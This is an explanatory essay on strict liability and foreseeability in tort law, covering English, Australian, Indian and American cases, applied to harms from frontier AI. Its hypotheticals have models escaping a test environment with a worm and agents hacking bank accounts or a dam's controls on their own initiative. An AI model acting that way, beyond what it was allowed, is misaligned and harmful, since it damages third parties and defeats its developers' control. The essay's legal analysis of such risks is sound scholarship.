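# Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities and unforeseeable harm from frontier AI

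## What is a foreseeability-based duty, and what would liability without one be?

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is a rule of the common law, the largely judge-made law of England, the United States and other countries with English legal roots. It requires people who carry on certain hazardous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, to pay for the harm those activities cause, however careful they were. Between 2024 and 2026, scholars and legislators proposed applying the rule, or a statute based on the same idea, to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which a handful of companies develop.

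Frontier AI developers already have legal duties, but most of these cover only risks that a reasonable developer could have anticipated, a limit lawyers call foreseeability. The limit matters more for AI than for most industries because developers train a model instead of writing out its behaviour, and they learn much of what it can do only afterwards. One possible remedy is a rule that makes the developer pay regardless, but whether it would remove the limit depends on how the ordinary law works.

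### Where foreseeability enters a negligence claim

Tort law lets a person who has suffered harm sue whoever caused it for compensation, even if they had no contract with each other. Its default rule is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Suppose a company releases an AI model that can operate computers. A customer uses it to cut an office building's power bill, and it switches off the refrigerators in a clinic on the ground floor, spoiling the clinic's vaccines. To recover from the company, the clinic must prove that it suffered a loss, that the company owed it a duty of care, that the company breached that duty, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss falls within the scope of liability.

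*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) states the general American position that a company owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. A judge who thinks that nobody could have expected danger to a clinic's vaccines might therefore end the case at once. American courts disagree about whether judges should do this. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an American Law Institute summary of the common law that influences courts but is not itself law, disapproves of it. According to *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009), the drafters object because judges decide duty and juries decide breach, so a judge who finds "no duty" because the harm was unforeseeable has taken a question away from the jury. Steenson (2023) cites a Utah court that quoted the Restatement's general duty in 2018,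 but also a 2014 Connecticut decision in which the court still first asked whether the defendant could have foreseen the specific harm. Arizona rejects the Restatement's framework but also keeps foreseeability out of duty, as an asbestos decision in the Caselaw Access Project confirms.

Even if foreseeability is removed from duty, it still matters in deciding breach. Section 3 of the Restatement lists three main factors for deciding whether someone was careless: the "foreseeable likelihood" of harm, its "foreseeable severity", and the burden of precautions. On Zipursky's reading, the jury should use the chance of harm that a reasonable person would have seen at the time, not the chance as it looks in hindsight. The defendant need not actually have seen it, and reasonable care sometimes includes seeking out information. A developer that ran no tests therefore cannot defend itself by saying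 it didn't know what ordinary tests would have shown.

Causation does not depend on foreseeability. The clinic must show that its vaccines would have survived if the company had taken the precautions it omitted.

Scope of liability limits a defendant's liability to harms arising from the risks that made the conduct a basis for liability. In the standard example, a father hands his child a loaded gun, and the child drops it on someone's foot. The father's carelessness led to the broken toe, but he is not liable for it, because the act was careless due to the risk of a shot, and an unloaded gun would have done the same damage. The Restatement's drafters regard this test as essentially consistent with a foreseeability test, but clearer. Zipursky points out that the two tests can give different results, since it is foreseeable that a child might drop a heavy object. But they give the same result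 for harms that nobody could have anticipated, because such harms cannot have been among the risks that made the conduct careless.

### The Hand formula

The best-known statement of how much care is due comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 a barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, ran against a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended, and he made the answer depend on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions.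 The owner is at fault if

B < P × L.

Hand thought it fair to require someone aboard during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour where barges were constantly being moved. He offered the algebra only as a possible aid, and Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that the test he applied differs somewhat from the one economists later named after him. The economists' version is still useful for seeing how the test treats a risk that nobody can identify.

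Suppose that having a person approve a model's riskier actions would cost its developer $30,000 and would prevent three possible accidents (the figures are invented):

- hazard A, which everyone knows about: 1/100 × $2,000,000 = $20,000
- hazard B, also known: 1/1,000 × $5,000,000 = $5,000
- hazard C, which nobody has identified: 1/200 × $4,000,000 = $20,000

Someone who knew everything would add up all three, get $45,000, and pay for the approval step. But P and L in a negligence case are the *foreseeable* likelihood and severity, so the court's total is $25,000. That is less than $30,000, and the developer who skips the approval step has taken reasonable care. If hazard C then comes about, the victim bears the $4 million. (In this example a general safeguard happens to work against C too. Often nobody could even name the right precaution, and then there is no B to weigh either.)

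However, if a reasonable developer would have looked for hazard C and found it, then C was foreseeable and goes back into the sum, whether or not this developer looked. The sum leaves out only hazards that a reasonable search would have missed.

### The same limit in AI statutes and in British safety law

California's legislators kept the foreseeability limit when they wrote rules specifically for AI. Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, makes large developers publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the act, defines that term as a "foreseeable and material risk" of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear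 weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A danger that nobody could foresee therefore falls outside both the framework and the risk assessments that large developers must summarise when they release a model.

One duty in the act applies whether or not anyone could have foreseen the event. Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury within 15 days of discovering it. They can do this without foresight because they report after the harm has happened, whereas a duty to prevent harm requires them to act beforehand.

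New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same phrase as California's law, "foreseeable and material risk", as quoted in the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states now share one definition. The earlier New York bill was even narrower: according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. In the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the definition of systemic risk from general-purpose models refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and the article on risk management for high-risk systems covers "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks".

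On its face, British workplace law is much stricter than negligence. The Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974 requires employers to keep workers and others safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". Breach is a crime, and once the prosecution has shown that people were exposed to a risk, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. *R v Tangerine Confectionery* (2011) concerned a sweet factory worker who reached into a machine to clear a blockage and was killed when it restarted. According to The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine*, the company argued that nobody could have foreseen his inexplicable decision to go in without isolating the machine first.

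The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. Lord Justice Hughes held that the prosecution had to show that the danger was foreseeable, but not the actual accident, and that employers must "think deliberately about things which are not obvious". But he also held that foreseeability is part of deciding whether a risk exists at all. In a passage quoted in Veal's *Controlled risks*, he doubted that an employer could practicably do anything to avoid a danger that nobody could foresee. Veal, a solicitor who acted in the case, concludes that employers need do nothing about wholly unforeseeable risks, though he doubts that there are many.

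Complacency does not excuse an employer either. In the Court of Appeal case *Exolum Pipeline System LTD v Health And Safety Executive* (2024), senior managers had sent workers to dig out a repair clamp on a high-pressure petrol pipeline without expecting a significant leak. The court treated their expectation as irrelevant because the existence of a foreseeable risk is "an objective issue of fact". So a foreseeability-based duty can be very demanding, with a reversed burden of proof and a criminal penalty, and still not cover dangers that no reasonable person could have anticipated.

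### What strict liability removes and what it leaves

Strict liability holds a defendant liable for harm they caused, even without proof that they were careless. *How Should AI Liability Work?*, a Hyperdimensional essay by a critic of the rule, gives the example of a neighbour whose dog gets through the fence and damages a car. The neighbour must pay, however well he built the fence. In American law the rule also covers abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon activities that remain highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care.

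A claimant under strict liability does not have to prove a breach, so the Hand formula does not apply. In the example above, the victim of hazard C collects $4 million from a developer who did nothing wrong. Strict liability only determines who bears the loss. Unlike SB 53 or the 1974 Act, it does not order the developer to take any precaution, including the approval step. Whether the prospect of paying would lead developers to guard against hazards they cannot identify is a separate question.

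The claimant must still prove that the rule applies to the activity, that she suffered harm, and that the activity caused it. With AI, causation may be the hardest of these to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses a model to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. Even if she does, other firms may have adapted the model or built it into their own services.

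A claimant must also show that her harm falls within the scope of strict liability. If a crate of dynamite slides off a lorry and breaks a bystander's foot, the owner is not strictly liable, because the injury did not result from the danger of explosion. This limit could make foreseeability relevant again. To apply it to AI, a court would need to identify the risks that make AI development dangerous enough for strict liability, and nobody can include a hazard among them before anyone has thought of it. Some strict liability regimes also expressly provide a development-risk defence for defects that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover.

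### Three kinds of ignorance

People who call a harm from AI "unforeseeable" can mean quite different things, and the case for strict liability varies with the meaning.

People sometimes call a harm unforeseeable when it is a *known hazard of unknown probability*. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who, while testing a model, prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. Experts might put the chance of this at one in a hundred or one in a million. Because they can still name the danger, a court can apply the Hand formula, although the parties will dispute the probability. The claimant then has a problem of evidence, but foreseeability does not bar the claim.

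An *unpredicted mechanism* is a known kind of harm that comes about in a way nobody predicted. In another scenario from van der Merwe and colleagues, a user tells a model to make money and it does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither user nor developer intended or predicted. Theft is a familiar harm, even though this route to it is new. The clinic's spoiled vaccines are another example. Courts have often accepted that the route need not be foreseeable, as in *Tangerine*. Lord Pearce reasoned similarly in the House of Lords in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). In a passage that the legal research service Alexi reproduces, he said that demanding too much precision would be unfair to the injured person, and that the accident before him was "but a variant of the foreseeable".

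An *unidentified hazard* is a kind of harm that nobody had thought of when the decision was made. Suppose, for example, that computer-generated speech turned out to carry inaudible patterns that disturb a certain heart implant, and that no engineer or cardiologist had ever suspected it. This harm is hazard C in the sum above. Lord Pearce's own test would exclude liability for it, because he held that a defendant is not liable for an accident "of a different type and kind" from anything the defendant could have foreseen.

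Whether a case involves an unpredicted mechanism or an unidentified hazard can depend on how the court describes the injury. The implant case involves a familiar harm with an unusual cause if the court describes it as injury from a malfunctioning medical device, but a new kind of harm if the court describes it as injury from synthetic speech. The definition of foreseeability does not determine which description a court should choose, and van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable for it seems unfair.

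## What did Rylands v Fletcher decide, and does foreseeability still matter under it?

Modern strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to an English dispute about a flooded coal mine. Around 1860 John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for their mill in Lancashire, and took no part in the work themselves. Disused mine workings lay under the site, including five vertical shafts full of soil and rubbish. The builders noticed the shafts but did not take reasonable care over them. As the reservoir filled, the water broke through into the old workings and flowed into a mine that Thomas Fletcher was working nearby.

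Fletcher first sued in negligence, which was difficult because the contractors were the careless ones. As Paterson notes in *Rylands v Fletcher into Negligence*, English courts then did not hold people liable for the negligence of their independent contractors. After losing in the Court of Exchequer in 1865, Fletcher argued that the mill owners were liable even if they had not been negligent.

### The two judgments and the modern claim

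In 1866 an appeal court, the Exchequer Chamber, unanimously found for Fletcher. Mr Justice Blackburn held that a person who brings onto his land, for his own purposes, something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in "at his peril". If it escapes, he must pay for the damage that naturally follows. Blackburn compared the water to straying cattle, the filth of a neighbour's privy and the fumes of an alkali works. He would excuse the defendant if the escape was the victim's own fault or, perhaps, if it resulted from an act of God, meaning a natural event that nobody could reasonably have guarded against.

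The House of Lords agreed in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), and Lord Cairns added a distinction between natural and non-natural uses of land. If water had collected during the natural use of the mill owners' land and drained into the mine, Fletcher would have had to protect himself. But the mill owners had brought the water there for a non-natural use, so they did it at their own peril. Lord Cranworth said the owner is responsible "however careful he may have been".

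Judges have since added conditions, most recently in the House of Lords' *Transco plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003). A claimant in England must now show that:

- the defendant brought or kept on land something that he knew, or ought to have known, would be exceptionally dangerous if it escaped, however unlikely an escape seemed
- this was an extraordinary and unusual use of land for that time and place
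- the thing escaped from land under the defendant's control
- the escape damaged the claimant's land or her rights in it
- the damage was of a type that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen.

The defendant still has a defence if the escape resulted from an act of God or of a stranger, if the claimant consented to the danger, or if a statute authorised the activity and the defendant carried it out without negligence. The statutory defence exempts many of the most dangerous projects from the rule. Lord Hoffmann pointed out in *Transco* that public alarm about reservoirs lay behind the 1868 decision, particularly after one near Sheffield burst in 1864 and killed about 250 people. Its owners had built it under statutory powers, so the victims could not have relied on the rule.

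### Escape from land and exceptional danger

In *Read v J Lyons & Co* (1947), the House of Lords declined to turn the rule into a general principle for dangerous enterprises. The government had sent Mrs Read to inspect munitions at a factory, where a shell exploded in August 1942 and injured her. She did not allege negligence but argued that people who make explosives should answer for the danger they create. She lost because nothing had escaped. Viscount Simon defined an escape as movement from a place the defendant occupies or controls to a place he does not, and Mrs Read was inside the factory when the shell exploded.

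*Transco* concerned a water pipe that served a block of 66 council flats in Stockport. In 1992 the pipe leaked unnoticed for so long that a railway embankment collapsed, leaving a high-pressure gas main unsupported. The gas company spent £93,681 on repairs and sued the council without alleging that carelessness had caused the leak. The Lords rejected the claim because they thought piping water to flats was ordinary and did not create the exceptional danger the rule requires. Lord Hoffmann also thought it relevant that owners commonly insure against this kind of damage. Lord Hobhouse disagreed about insurance, arguing that premiums cost money and that the person who creates a risk should bear that cost.

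Three of the Lords also treated personal injury as outside the rule. They reasoned that the rule is part of private nuisance, the branch of tort law that protects people's use and enjoyment of their land, and that personal injury does not harm an interest in land. Counsel in the case could not find any reported claim since the Second World War that had succeeded under the rule.

### Cambridge Water: damage that nobody foresaw

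The House of Lords established the requirement of foreseeable damage in *Cambridge Water Company v Eastern Counties Leather plc* (1993), the closest English precedent for an unidentified hazard. Eastern Counties Leather ran a tannery and degreased pelts with perchloroethene (PCE), a solvent also common in dry-cleaning and household use. Until 1976, workers tipped PCE into the machines from drums and regularly spilled a little on the concrete floor, where people expected it to evaporate.

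At least 3,200 litres instead reached the chalk below, where a layer of marl stopped it about 50 metres down. The solvent pooled there and slowly dissolved into the groundwater, which carried it away at about eight metres a day. After nine months it reached a borehole 1.3 miles from the tannery. Cambridge Water bought the borehole in September 1976, after tests showed that the water was wholesome.

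New instruments later made it possible to measure PCE in parts per billion, and a European directive of 1980 set limits for it in drinking water. In August 1983 a chemist at the laboratory that tested Cambridge Water's supply tested the tap water at his own home and found PCE. Samples from his house and his neighbours' averaged 38.5 micrograms per litre. The British limit that took effect in 1985 was 1 microgram per litre. Nobody established that the water was dangerous to health, but the company could no longer lawfully supply it. It closed the borehole and spent nearly £1 million developing another source.

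The trial judge found that before 1976 a reasonable supervisor at the tannery would not have expected spilled solvent to reach the aquifer, or to have any noticeable effect on the water if it did. The only harm the supervisor could have foreseen was that fumes from a large spill might overcome somebody. The Court of Appeal nevertheless held the tannery strictly liable and awarded just over £1 million plus interest. The Lords unanimously reversed that decision.

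Lord Goff, who gave the reasons, started with Blackburn's references to things "likely" to do mischief, to an owner who "knows" that they are mischievous, and to "natural and anticipated consequences". Lord Goff thought these words suggested that the owner had to know of the danger, or at least be able to foresee it. The liability was strict because taking care to prevent an escape was no defence.

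Lord Goff's other main argument came from the law of nuisance. Blackburn had not thought he was making new law, and the legal scholar F. H. Newark had argued in 1949 that the rule simply extended nuisance to isolated escapes. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, a case about oil spilled in Sydney Harbour, the Privy Council had already limited damages in nuisance to foreseeable harm. Lord Goff saw no good reason to treat an isolated escape more strictly. He also thought it unjust to let someone recover for unforeseeable damage to land when a person ordinarily could not recover for an unforeseeable physical injury.

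Lord Goff considered whether the courts should develop the rule into general strict liability for ultrahazardous operations, as American courts were doing, so that businesses would absorb the cost of accidents as an overhead. However, *Read* was an obstacle, and the Law Commission, which reviews English law, had warned in 1970 that such a category would be uncertain and hard to apply. Lord Goff preferred to leave the task to Parliament, which could name the activities and set precise terms. He also inferred that even the American rule covered only activities that any reasonable person carrying them on would obviously recognise as capable of causing harm.

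English courts had not always insisted on foreseeable damage. In *West v Bristol Tramways* (1908), a tramway company laid creosoted wooden blocks between its rails, and the fumes damaged plants in a nearby nursery garden. Such blocks had been used for years without known harm, but the court held the company liable under the rule. *Rainham Chemical Works* (1921) arose from an explosion of dinitrophenol, a chemical that had never been known to explode, but the Lords did not consider whether this mattered. Lord Goff found little guidance in either decision. *West* still matters here because it shows that the English rule had reached a hazard nobody had identified, before *Cambridge Water* required foreseeability.

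Here too, whether the damage was foreseeable depends on how it is described. If it is described as pollution of a neighbour's well, the Sawston borehole suffered a familiar harm through an unpredicted mechanism. In *Ballard v Tomlinson* (1885), a brewery had won damages after sewage from a printing house contaminated its well. The Lords instead asked what people could have foreseen from spills of this particular solvent, and the trial judge had found that they could not have foreseen any environmental damage.

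Lord Goff also refused to hold the tannery liable for later damage, even though the pools of PCE were still dissolving long after its dangers became known. By the time the danger became foreseeable, the solvent had passed beyond the tannery's control and was "irretrievably lost in the ground below". He thought the tannery should then face no greater liability than negligence law would impose.

Liability for the escape itself remains strict. Lord Hoffmann explained in *Transco* that a defendant can be liable even if he could not have foreseen the escape, but only for foreseeable kinds of damage. If the tannery had known that PCE could ruin drinking water, and had stored it in a tank that failed for a reason no engineer could have predicted, it would still have been liable. Lord Goff called the storage of substantial quantities of chemicals on industrial premises "an almost classic case of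 non-natural use", so the tannery could not have avoided liability by showing that its methods were common in the industry.

### Australia and India

Australia's highest court abandoned the rule three months later in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones Property Ltd* (1994). A contractor was welding at the port authority's premises in Tasmania, close to cardboard cartons of Isolite, an insulating material that burns fiercely once it catches fire. The resulting fire destroyed frozen vegetables that General Jones kept in cold stores there. Five of the seven judges held the authority liable in negligence rather than under the rule.

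According to Paterson, the majority found the rule's key terms too vague to apply. Courts had held that water, gas, electricity and explosives fell within the rule, and also that they did not. The majority also thought that negligence had grown to cover almost every case in which the rule would help a claimant. To make up for the loss of the rule, they held that someone who allows a dangerous activity on his premises must ensure that his contractors take reasonable care, and that choosing them well is not enough. Fletcher could have won on that basis, since careless builders caused the damage he suffered. The majority added that where the danger is great enough, reasonable care may amount "practically to a guarantee of safety".

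Paterson welcomed the decision as clearer than the old law, while the two dissenting judges thought it weakened neighbours' protection. In *Transco*, Lord Walker objected that it ignored the difficulty of proving negligence against a powerful company, whereas strict liability makes the company prove a defence. Its reach has also been disputed in Australia. A *Case Note* (2008) on *Transfield Services v Hall* reports that the New South Wales Court of Appeal rejected any special doctrine of extra-hazardous activities. English and Australian law give the same result for an unidentified hazard, because the Australian duty covers only reasonably foreseeable risks.

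India's Supreme Court made liability stricter than it is under the English rule. On December 4, 1985, a year after the Bhopal disaster, oleum, a fuming form of sulphuric acid, leaked from a Shriram chemical plant in Delhi. In *M.C. Mehta v Union of India* (1986), Chief Justice Bhagwati held that an enterprise engaged in a hazardous or inherently dangerous activity is absolutely liable to everyone harmed by an accident in it. Victims can recover for personal injury and need not show that anything escaped from land. None of the English exceptions applies, so sabotage is no defence. Bhagwati reasoned that only the enterprise has the resources to discover hazards and guard against them. He also wanted compensation to increase with the enterprise's size and wealth, so that it would deter.

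The court left the victims of the leak to bring ordinary claims rather than awarding them compensation itself. Chief Justice Misra later suggested, in the Bhopal litigation, that the principle was a passing remark that did not bind other courts. The Supreme Court rejected that view in *Indian Council for Enviro-Legal Action v Union of India* (1996), where toxic sludge from chemical plants at Bichhri in Rajasthan had polluted the village's wells. It held the operators absolutely liable and made them pay for the clean-up.

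Indian judges have since applied strict or absolute liability beyond chemical plants, though they do not always distinguish the two. In *M.P. Electricity Board v Shail Kumari* (2002), a man cycling home died after riding over a live wire hidden by rainwater. The Supreme Court held the electricity board liable despite its claim that someone else had tampered with the supply. Parliament instructed the National Green Tribunal, a specialist environmental court, to apply the principle of no fault to accidents. The day after styrene vapour leaked from LG Polymers' plant at Visakhapatnam in 2020, the tribunal ordered the company to deposit 500 million rupees.

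None of these decisions settles whether strict liability covers a hazard nobody had identified. People already knew that oleum, toxic sludge, live wires and styrene were dangerous. *Shail Kumari* describes the basis of strict liability as the "foreseeable risk inherent in the very nature of such activity". *Mehta* removed the English defences, but a court must still decide that an activity is hazardous, which would be hard if nobody had known of any danger in it.

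### Stolen weights and networked agents

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from a developer's servers. He uses the model to break into a dam's controls and floods a farm. The farmer sues the developer under the English rule.

The dangerous thing would have to be the weights. A textbook chapter, *The Rule in Rylands V Fletcher*, confines the rule to physical objects that escape and do damage. Weights are data, and the developer still has its own copy after the theft. The farmer could reply that courts have sometimes applied the rule to electricity, which is not an everyday object either. She would also have to show that the developer ought to have recognised an exceptionally high risk if the weights got out. The developer's own tests of the model's hacking ability might help her show this.

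The land would be the data centre. If the developer rents its computers from a cloud company, it may control the servers without occupying the building, and it is unclear whether control of the servers would satisfy Viscount Simon's definition. Copying the weights to a machine elsewhere might then count as an escape. But the thief is a stranger, whose act gives the developer a defence. Lord Hoffmann accepted in *Transco* that this defence was the law, but he criticised it because a serious policy of making enterprises pay for their risks would not leave victims to pursue the vandal.

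Suppose instead that there is no thief. The developer runs an agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software, and the agent breaks into the dam's controls on its own initiative. The developer can no longer blame a stranger, but the farmer will find it harder to show an escape. The developer deliberately connected the model to the network, and the model stays on the servers while only its commands travel. If the farmer argues that the commands are the dangerous thing, the developer can object that it never collected or kept them on its land.

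In either case a court would also have to decide whether running the model was an extraordinary use of land, and the answer could change over time. Lord Walker observed that people once regarded vehicles with internal combustion engines as dangerous innovations and now regard them as basic necessities. The farmer at least suffered damage to land, and anyone could foresee that type of damage from a hacked dam. Neither a customer whose bank account the agent emptied nor the patient in the heart-implant example would have a claim under the rule. The patient's claim would fail both because her loss is a personal injury and because nobody could have foreseen it.

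Lord Goff's reasoning about the pools of solvent suggests that discovering a new hazard later would affect liability differently for stolen weights and for an agent the developer still runs. Stolen weights, like the PCE, cannot be retrieved, so the discovery would probably not make the developer strictly liable for the harm that followed. A developer that keeps running an agent after learning of the hazard still controls it and can foresee the damage from then on.

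The Indian rule would avoid most of these obstacles, since it requires neither land nor an escape, covers personal injury and allows no defence based on a thief's actions. The farmer would still have to persuade the court that developing or running the model was a hazardous or inherently dangerous activity.

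## When does American law call an activity abnormally dangerous?

American courts at first resisted *Rylands*. Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)* reprints New York's *Losee v Buchanan* (1873), in which a paper mill's steam boiler exploded and flew through several of a neighbour's buildings. The court questioned *Rylands* and held that someone who runs a boiler with care and skill is not liable if it explodes. If a manufacturing defect caused the explosion, the neighbour had to prove that the owner knew of the defect or could have found it by examination or known tests.

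Explosives became the main exception. Most states came to hold blasters liable without proof of negligence, and New York joined them in *Spano v Perini Corp* (1969), one of the decisions in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*. Contractors building a tunnel in Brooklyn had set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from Ann Spano's garage, and she blamed them for wrecking it. An 1893 precedent required her to prove negligence unless the blast had thrown rocks or other material onto her property. Chief Judge Fuld overruled the precedent. He reasoned that nobody was trying to stop the contractors from blasting and that the only question was whether they or their neighbour should pay for the damage.

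The American Law Institute turned the explosives cases and *Rylands* into a general rule, which it has formulated three times. The rule does not require an escape from land and it covers personal injury, so American claimants avoid two of the obstacles that defeat claims in England.

### The three Restatements

The first Restatement of Torts (1938) called such activities "ultrahazardous" and set two conditions, which the Supreme Court of Alaska quoted in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978). The activity had to involve a risk of serious harm that "cannot be eliminated by the exercise of the utmost care", and it could not be a matter of common usage. The Restatement gave explosives as an example, because no precaution makes it reasonably certain that they will not explode and comparatively few people handle them. Even this early version relied on foresight, since section 519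 made a defendant liable only to people whom he "should recognize as likely to be harmed" if the activity went wrong.

The Second Restatement (1977) changed the name to "abnormally dangerous" and replaced the two conditions with six factors. Under section 520, a court considers:

- whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings
- how likely it is that the resulting harm will be great
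- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how far the activity is a matter of common usage
- whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where it is carried on
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The drafters intended judges rather than juries to weigh the factors. An activity can qualify without meeting all six, but it will ordinarily need several. Because the factors include location and value, the same activity can be abnormally dangerous in one place and not in another. The drafters wrote in their comments that a properly run oil well in rural Texas or Oklahoma is not abnormally dangerous, though courts in Kansas and Indiana had reached the opposite conclusion about oil wells. The Supreme Court of Alaska refused to use the six factors for explosives because it thought that weighing the degree of risk, the difficulty of removing the risk and the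 suitability of the place would bring back something like a negligence standard.

The Third Restatement (2010) returned to two conditions. Under section 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when all actors exercise reasonable care. "All actors" includes victims and third parties, so a danger that arises only when somebody is careless does not count. Location and value are no longer separate factors. *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (Simmons, 2009) quotes a comment from the 2005 draft that the value people derive from the activity "is not a direct factor".

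The common usage condition protects many defendants. Shavell (2018) finds that common activities avoid strict liability however dangerous they are, and that courts interpret "common" so broadly that very few activities are clearly uncommon. He also finds that only American law has this condition, although the English requirement of an extraordinary and unusual use of land seems close to it.

Each state's courts choose which version of the Restatement to follow, if any. Washington's highest court adopted a draft of the Second Restatement's test in 1971, and Maine's highest court adopted sections 519 and 520 in a blasting case that appears in Open Casebook. The choice can matter for a hazard nobody had identified, because the Second Restatement's six factors do not include the word "foreseeable".

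### A petrol tanker in Olympia

The Washington Supreme Court's *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972) shows how far strict liability can go beyond negligence. In 1967, Aaron Kuhlman was driving a petrol tanker near Olympia when the tank trailer it was pulling came loose, crashed through a fence and landed on the road below. Carol House, who was 17, drove into the spilled petrol and died in the fire.

Kuhlman had inspected the lights, hitch, air hoses and tyres before setting out. The defendants produced records of regular servicing, and evidence that both main springs had broken under stress that no inspection could have predicted. A jury found in their favour, but the court reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial on damages alone.

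The court's main reason was the danger of moving thousands of gallons of petrol at speed among other traffic. Reasonable care by the haulier could not protect the public from hidden flaws in the metal, defects in the road or other people's negligence. The Third Restatement would not count other people's negligence, because it assumes that everyone takes reasonable care. The court added that a petrol fire usually destroys the evidence of what went wrong, so a claimant who had to prove negligence might fail because the accident was so severe. Under *Losee*, the claim would have failed if the accident had been caused by a flaw that no known test could find.

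The rule applied whether or not the defendants knew how a trailer might come loose, but everyone knew that spilled petrol burns. The court contrasted the tanker with a burst water main in Seattle, for which it had refused to impose strict liability a year earlier. Before that break, the water system had failed only in an earthquake, and the pipe had many more years of expected life. The judges took this record as evidence that running the system was not abnormally dangerous.

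### A leaking tank car near Chicago

An appeal court reached the opposite conclusion in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990). In January 1979 Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile into a leased railway tank car in Louisiana. Acrylonitrile is flammable, highly toxic and possibly carcinogenic. A week later, workers at a switching yard just south of Chicago saw liquid gushing from the car's bottom outlet, whose lid had broken. About a quarter of the load escaped, and the authorities evacuated nearby homes for a few hours. The railway company that ran the yard spent $981,022.75 on decontamination, and the trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable for that sum.

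Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, reversed the decision. Applying Illinois law, he used the six factors to ask whether care could have prevented the accident and, if not, whether it would help to move the activity, reduce it or replace it with something else. The first question concerns the care level, which is how carefully people carry on an activity, and the second concerns the activity level, which is how much of it they do, or whether they do it at all.

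Posner reasoned that negligence law works well enough when care can prevent an accident. When care cannot prevent it, strict liability gives the operator a reason to consider changes that negligence law would not prompt. A blaster who must pay for all the damage might choose a different site or use a wrecking ball. Posner's model case was *Guille v Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden and a crowd trampled the crops while trying to rescue him. Even a skilled balloonist could not guarantee a precise landing at the time, but he could have flown over a sparsely populated area instead of a city.

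Posner found that the acrylonitrile leak failed both tests. The chemical could not eat through a properly maintained valve, so somebody must have been careless, whether Cyanamid, the company that leased it the car, the railway that carried the car, or the yard itself. Rerouting did not look promising, because the country's rail network runs through hubs in large cities, and a detour around Chicago might raise the chance of an accident by making the journey longer and using worse track. The yard's lawyers had not suggested that Cyanamid could make a safer chemical instead. They had also conceded that their argument would make shippers strictly liable for the 52 substances that ranked as more hazardous than acrylonitrile on a list of the highest-volume hazardous shipments. Posner sent the case back for the trial judge to consider negligence.

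Posner also held that abnormal dangerousness is a property of activities rather than substances. The relevant activity was transporting acrylonitrile by rail through populated areas, and Cyanamid was mainly the chemical's manufacturer. A manufacturer does not engage in an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous when other people handle or use it, even if that danger is foreseeable. He distinguished *Siegler* partly because the defendant there was the haulier, and partly because a petrol truck might explode even if its driver took due care.

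Under his approach, strict liability would rarely apply, because after most accidents a court can find someone who might have been more careful, and it would then usually leave the claimant to prove negligence. A court can also conclude too quickly that care would have prevented the accident. In *Siegler*, the defendants' own evidence suggested that care had not been enough.

### Where foreseeability comes back

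Under the Third Restatement, whether an activity is abnormally dangerous depends partly on which dangers were foreseeable. The test is objective, as in negligence, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance of a danger that others would have recognised. A danger that no reasonable person could have anticipated does not count, however severe it later proves to be. If a company stored dinitrophenol before anyone had reason to think it could explode, as in the English *Rainham* case, the risk of explosion could not bring the storage within section 20. The company would be strictly liable only if another risk made the storage abnormally dangerous, and then only for the kind of harm that risk involved.

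The rules for animals follow the same pattern. The owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm it causes, even if he knows of nothing bad about that particular animal, because people already recognise its category as dangerous. Under section 23 of the Third Restatement, the owner of any other animal is strictly liable only if he "knows or has reason to know" of an abnormal dangerous tendency. In *Rhodes v MacHugh* (2015), a ram that had previously been friendly attacked 82-year-old Jay Rhodes, who spent 16 days in hospital. Rhodes would not accuse the ram's owner, an old friend, of negligence, and argued instead that everyone knows rams in general are dangerous. The Washington Court of Appeals refused to extend strict liability to all rams, so Rhodes recovered nothing.

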